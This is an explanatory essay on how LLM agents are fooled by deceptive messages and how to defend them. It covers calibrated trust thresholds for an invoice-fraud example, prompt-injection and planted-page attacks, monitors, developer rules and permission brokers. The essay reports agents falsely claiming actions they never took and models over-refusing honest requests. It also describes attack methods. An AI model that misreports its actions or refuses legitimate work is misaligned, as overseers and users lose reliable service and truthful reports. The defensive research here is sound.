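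Even the clear effects don't prove that models overweight true details. If a faulty calculator's last digits are random, a wrong answer has a one in ten chance of ending correctly, so a correct last digit has a likelihood ratio of 10 and should make the model more confident in the answer. If the source is a deceiver who always gets the last digit right, the ratio is 1 and the digit shouldn't change the model's confidence. A model that doesn't know which kind of source it faces may be applying a rule that suits random errors to deliberate deception.

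### When the mistake is in the prior

The same study suggests that models may also seem too easily convinced because they discount their initial preferences. Kawada and Kellis measured, on the log-odds scale, how much of a model's initial preference between two answers remained after a message proposed one of them. A Bayesian would keep all of it and add the new evidence, but the nine models kept only 20% to 65%. They kept less when the proposal came from a tool than when it came from a user, and with tool results Gemma-4-E4B kept none.

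Suppose an agent starts with a 5% belief that an email is genuine but keeps only 40% of its initial log-odds. Its belief would rise to 24% before it considered the message's content. If it then gave the invoice number its correct likelihood ratio of 3, its belief would reach 48%, and the measured weight would be 2.6. The excess weight would come from underweighting how rare genuine requests are, but it would look as if the agent had overrated the invoice number. To separate the two mistakes, a researcher needs a comparison message without the detail.

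### Fitting details and expert labels

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev for the conjunction fallacy. On the original Linda problem, Jev correctly judged an occupation more probable than the same occupation plus membership of an activist group in all 500 responses. On an edited version with the same logic, it was wrong in all 500. Jev may have learned the answer to a famous problem without learning the rule. If so, good results on the original problem are weak evidence that a model will resist a well-chosen detail in a new story.

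Models that judge other models' work also respond to labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) attached source labels to pairs of answers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them. Both models favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, a human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. An expert label would be useful evidence if it were reliable, but the judges could read the answers themselves.

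There is less evidence on fabricated citations. In 2024, Wan and colleagues reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that models of the time relied mainly on a web page's relevance to the question and largely ignored scientific references. Later work suggests that arguments from authority can sway models. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions they had answered correctly, after checking that a bare false claim did not persuade them. On one set of questions, GPT-4 withstood three arguments from fabricated authority in only 39.2% of cases, compared with 74.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The arguments drew on both true and invented facts, and the researchers did not test the true facts separately.

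### Which explanations have direct evidence?

A true detail might help a deceiver by making the false claim fit its surroundings. Kawada and Kellis provide direct evidence that fit with a model's own expectations matters. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, but similar wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. Evidence about fit within a message is weaker. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models convicted more often when the evidence formed a coherent story, but they were following a rule that told them to judge by explanations. ContextLure's true details helped slightly, but invented details might have helped too.

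Models may also use a text's style to infer who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by putting text written in a user's style inside the tags that mark a tool's output. Internally, the models still represented much of it as the user's. This is direct evidence that style can override such tags, but the experiment did not vary whether any detail was true. A correct name could make a message look more like the user's, although the name experiment found almost no gain from including one.

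The arithmetic results are direct evidence that some models substitute an easy check for a hard one. Nobody has yet shown this in an agent that checks an invoice but neglects the bank account. I find substitution the most plausible explanation for the invoice fraud, because the agent can truthfully report that the ledger lookup succeeded, but the evidence for it still comes from last-digit checks in arithmetic.

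### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use four kinds of email about a supplier's new account. Suppose that 5% of such emails are genuine, and that genuine senders and impostors are equally likely to quote an invoice number. Of those who quote one, 90% of genuine senders and 30% of impostors get it right.

| Invoice number in the email | What the agent can see in the ledger | Correct belief that the sender is genuine |
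|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5% |
| Right | Nothing | 5% |
| Wrong | No match | 0.7% |
| Right | A match | 13.6% |

Each email would come in two versions. In one, the new account is real and the supplier's file contains a confirmation that the company obtained by calling a number it already had. In the other, the account is false and the file contains no confirmation. The agent would have to open the file to tell which version it had received. If it opened the file less often when the invoice number matched, that would be direct evidence that the easy check had replaced the hard one. The versions with real accounts would also show whether an agent was refusing every request.

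The researcher would tell the agent the rates and then change one of them. If 90% of impostors also get the number right, a match should not change the agent's belief. If the agent's belief still rose as much as before, the agent would be responding to the truth of the detail and ignoring how easily an impostor could get it. The researcher should use a separate copy of the conversation to ask for the agent's belief, so that the question doesn't affect what the agent does.

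The researcher would need about 385 runs of each version to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in how often the agent changes the account, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With eight versions, that is 3,080 runs per model for each set of rates. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 runs of each version. The runs should also use many different suppliers and emails, because repeating ten emails hundreds of times would mostly show how the model responds to those ten.

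## What would calibrated trust look like in an agent?

An agent with calibrated trust would act on a claim only when it was confident enough, given the harm a mistake would do. In the invoice example, the matching number doesn't provide nearly enough confidence to act, but a phone call to the supplier can provide just enough.

### How sure the agent needs to be

Suppose that a correct action gains *B*, a mistaken one loses *L*, and doing nothing leaves the company where it was. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting gains this much on average:

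*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The result is positive only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*)

Suppose paying the thief would lose $20,000, and promptly updating a real supplier's details would save $200 in delays. The agent should change the account only if it is more than 20,000 ÷ 20,200 = 99.0% sure that the new account is right. The invoice number brought its confidence to 13.6%, and changing the account at that level would lose about $17,200 on average.

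Less harmful actions need less confidence. Suppose that forwarding the email to a clerk wastes $5 if the email is fraudulent and saves $50 if it is genuine. The agent should then forward the email if the probability that it is genuine is above 9.1%. The invoice number raises that probability from 5% to 13.6%, so it should change the agent's decision.

Suppose the agent has someone call the supplier on a number already on file to ask about the new account. Genuine senders pass this check 95% of the time, since the supplier doesn't always answer, and impostors pass 0.1% of the time. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 950 and raises the agent's belief that the sender is genuine from 13.6% to 99.3%, just enough to act. Without the invoice number, the same call would have raised that belief from 5% to only 98.0%.

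That margin is thin, and it depends on how rarely an impostor can pass.

| Impostors who pass the call | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 95 | 93.8% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 60.0% |

The call meets the threshold only if at most about 0.15% of impostors pass it. A company probably can't tell whether that rate is 0.1% or 1%, so letting an agent estimate its own confidence and go ahead at 99.0% would be unwise. A standing rule that nobody changes an account without a call is probably safer, and the arithmetic is more useful for deciding which checks to require.

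It can also show how much a check is worth. If 5% of requests are genuine and the invoice number matches, calling gains about $26 per request from real changes the agent can now make and loses about $17 from the rare impostor who passes. The call is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about $9. At a firm where 95% of requests are genuine, the call is worth about $186, because even after the invoice number matches, the agent is only 98.3% confident that the request is genuine, which is too low to act without calling.

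### Checks the sender can't prepare for

The agent should choose what to check and test the target claim itself. The caller should ask whether the new account number belongs to the supplier, rather than whether invoice 4471 is real or whether the supplier sent the email. If 2% of genuine requests contain a wrong account number, confirming only the sender would leave the agent 97.4% sure that the account number is correct, which is below the threshold.

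The phone number has to come from a record that the sender could not have influenced. In one case from Mao and colleagues, planted text on a web page led an agent to change a number in the user's contacts file. Anyone who later used that number for a check could have reached the attacker. An agent that reads outside mail should therefore not be able to edit the contact details it relies on for checks.

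Even after a successful call, the agent still has to check permission against a record outside the conversation that neither the sender nor the model can edit, such as a list of who may change supplier accounts. Boots's agents overstepped much less often when they had instructions to check evidence and scope along with trusted results.

He and colleagues tested how agents use such checks. Their benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. In each task, GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who talks to an agent that can use simulated payment, messaging and other apps. In the two easier levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can contact relatives or colleagues who will truthfully deny the story. In the third level, the attacker has rich personal details and the agent has no way to check the story. In the fourth, accomplices control the channels the agent would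 use to check, and they confirm the lie.

Attack success rose sharply at the third level, and He and colleagues conclude that access to independent checks is the primary defence. This is plausible, but attackers also had more personal details at that level, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the loss of checks and how much from better anchor details. At the fourth level, some agents contacted a family member, heard an accomplice confirm the story, and went ahead with more confidence than before, so a check through a channel the attacker controls can be worse than no check.

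On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models without extra training or safety instructions verified an average of only about 14.5% of the claims they could have verified. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate, at 31.6%, but attacks on it still succeeded 75.0% of the time. GPT-6 verified 13.8% and had the lowest attack success rate, 16.9%. Models that checked more were not reliably better protected, partly because some of the channels for checking claims were closed or compromised.

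Agents also claimed to have taken steps they had not taken. Across the 160 Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have taken an action for which it had called no tool. One agent said it had already called the police. The software that controls payments should therefore check the tool log for the verification call and ignore the agent's statement that it has verified the account.

### Does anything establish the claim?

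An agent that has only posts or web pages to rely on can at least check whether any of them establishes the conclusion. Hu and colleagues built the Grounded Monitor to do this. The program, which needs the claim in advance, uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each post with the claim and give it one of four labels, illustrated here for the claim that an airport has closed.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
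|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Proves the claim if the post is accurate | A post quotes the official closure notice |
| Abductive | Makes the claim plausible without proving it | Stranded passengers fill the terminal |
| Undermines | Counts against the claim | A flight has just taken off |
| Irrelevant | Has no bearing on the claim | The airport has a new café |

The monitor then scores how strongly the posts promote the claim. It adds the number of posts of the first two kinds, subtracts the number that undermine the claim, divides by half the total number of posts (rounded up), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post has the label "grounds".

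Suppose an agent reads eight posts about the airport. Three are abductive, one undermines the claim, and four are irrelevant. The score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the alarm goes off. If one of the irrelevant posts had instead quoted a closure notice, the alarm would not have gone off.

After an alarm, the agent sees a warning that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it. The agent still sees every post and can answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".

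Hu and colleagues tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using four open-weight models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They counted a decision as correct if the agent accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. The monitor and the extra answer together improved accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names. When the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

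These gains look smaller next to the 66.4% that an agent would score by always answering "uncertain", which would be right for all 158 rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the posts with fictional names, and each scored lower on the posts with real names. The test also can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of letting the agents answer "uncertain".

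The monitor often misses good support, which is its main weakness. It found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of the sets about true claims. Most of the other sets probably triggered false alarms, since posts promoted true claims about as strongly as they promoted rumours. The monitor misses support partly because it judges posts one at a time. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart might prove that a plane was descending rapidly, but neither proves it alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check such chains of reasoning.

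The monitor also doesn't check whether a post is true. A false post announcing the airport's closure would presumably get the label "grounds" and silence the alarm, as would the thief's email, which states outright that the supplier has changed banks. The monitor is designed to catch true statements that suggest a false conclusion, so an agent would need to check the source separately to catch a plain lie.

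### What too much suspicion costs

A simpler defence is to tell the agent to be more careful. Chen and colleagues gave three search agents an extra prompt that ranked sources by quality, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and warned that web pages might be hostile.

| Model | Attack success without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
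| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

The prompt lowered attack success for every model, but roughly a third to four-fifths of it remained. Requiring several independent sources is also a weak rule when one attacker can write three pages that look unrelated.

The surrounding software also affected how often attacks succeeded, but the direction depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues ran the same models in OpenClaw's standard setup instead, attacks succeeded less often against DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded slightly more often overall, and forged authorities succeeded 31.8 percentage points more often. A company can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect another.

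Suspicion can also make an agent reject real things. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend OpenClaw skills, add-ons that let an agent do a particular job. Each request had two versions, one with genuine search results and one in which three planted pages promoted a skill that didn't exist.

| Result in 10 requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine results: wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills | 8 | 0 |
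| Genuine results: gave no useful answer | 10 | 0 |
| Planted pages: recommended the invented skill | 0 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every fake but didn't help with the real product, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the user a command to install the fake each time. Neither model showed it could tell real skills from invented ones. In a wider test with planted pages for three products, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

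Claude's false rejections seem to have been specific to OpenClaw and to risky requests. It made none in response to three requests about a rival agent or eight about ordinary developer tools. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when four of the scenarios were changed to ask only for read access, such as a summary of flight prices instead of automatic booking, though it still gave no useful answer in three of them. These samples are tiny, but caution that increases with the stakes is at least the right pattern.

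He and colleagues also measured wrongful refusals, using tasks where real contacts made honest requests. GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of these requests. Extra safety instructions reduced successful attacks on it from 18.1% to 0.6% on the Chinese tasks, but raised wrongful refusals to 55.0%. The percentages for honest tasks are consistent with a sample of only 40, so the rise in refusals could be a difference of four tasks.

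Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose 95% of requests to change bank details are genuine, and the same rates apply to them. If each fraud costs $20,000 and each wrongly refused request costs $200, the safety instructions would prevent about $175 in fraud losses per request and add about $19 in costs from wrongful refusals. If a fraud cost only $200, they would prevent less than $2 in losses, while wrongful refusals would still cost about $19.

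Most other models made the opposite error, completing more than 86% of the honest requests but verifying fewer than 28% before acting. He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B by rewarding each useful check and penalizing dangerous actions during simulated attacks. Afterwards it completed 87.5% of honest requests, nearly all of them after a check, and wrongly refused 5.0%. Attacks still succeeded 38.8% of the time, down from 84.3%, so the model remained far short of the standard the invoice example requires.

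### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it, so these rules describe intended behavior.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the order of authority in use since September 2025: root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally default guidelines. In the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, the rule was that models should treat instructions in attachments and tool results as information by default, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under that rule, an agent can investigate an email claiming that the finance director has approved a payment, but it should not treat the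 email as approval.

In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance that models may sometimes treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This is sensible when a user asks an agent to follow a manual. It is harder to apply to the doctored bill in Ma and colleagues' test, where paying the new account seemed to be what the user wanted.

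Rules about instructions also don't cover how to handle false information, such as an email that merely states that the supplier has a new account. OpenAI came closer to addressing this in August 2026, when it updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI's principles for agents may be more useful here than its order of authority. Under those principles, agents should stay within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to and prefer actions they can reverse. A user who asks an agent to process invoices has not obviously agreed to let it change suppliers' accounts. The agent could instead save the proposed change as a draft, which is easy to undo.

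The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach. Under it, Claude should by default doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information. If another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Claude should also be warier of requests to relax its behaviour than of requests to be more careful. This is consistent with the acting threshold, since wrongly believing a request for more caution usually does little harm.

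Neither company's rules can make a model recognize every lie. A model might follow them perfectly, look for confirmation, and find a convincing forgery.

### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

OpenAI argues that developers should expect some deceptions to succeed and should limit the damage. To catch a well-made deceptive message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps each customer's refunds.

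OpenAI finds where an agent needs limits by looking for a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice example, the email is the source and the ability to change bank details is the sink. The company using the agent can't prevent strangers from sending emails, but it can require a second person to approve each change in a separate system before the agent can make it.

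ChatGPT has a protection of this kind called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the model is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. This protection doesn't depend on the agent detecting the deception.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that pass work to other agents. In its system, a person grants the first agent a signed digital token that lists what the agent may do. When that agent delegates part of the job, a separate program called a broker issues a new token, which can narrow the permissions but never widen them. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks that the token is valid, belongs to the agent presenting it, and covers the action.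 No language model takes part in the decision, so a persuasive message cannot change it.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over a subagent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker, and all 8,100 when the subagent inherited a broad login. The size of that gap depends on how large they made the system and how narrow they made each task, but the more general result is that the broker limited the attacker to what the task required. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a serious objection. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

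The broker does not check whether a permitted action is wise. If the token lets the agent change any supplier's account, the thief's request will pass every check. A token that lets the agent pay invoice 4471 only to the account already on file would stop the thief, even if the agent believed the email. The broker also has to identify the agent correctly. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token.

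A cap on single payments has a similar gap, because it would not stop many small ones. Attackers in the study by He and colleagues often began with a small request, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and worked up to ¥3,000 or more, while the agents judged each payment separately. The software should therefore also cap the total over a day or a month.

Limiting the possible loss can let an agent act with less certainty. If the company could never lose more than $500 to a false account, the threshold in the invoice example would fall from 99.0% to 71.4%. The phone call alone would then be enough, but the invoice number alone still wouldn't be.

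Limits also stop honest requests, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often its own protections do this. Asking the user to confirm is less restrictive than blocking, but it takes the user's time, and someone who confirms dozens of harmless transfers a day may stop reading them.

How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends mostly on the job. A company whose suppliers rarely change banks loses little if every change has to wait for a clerk. But a shopping agent that is supposed to find new sellers couldn't do much of what the user wanted if it weren't allowed to pay unfamiliar accounts.
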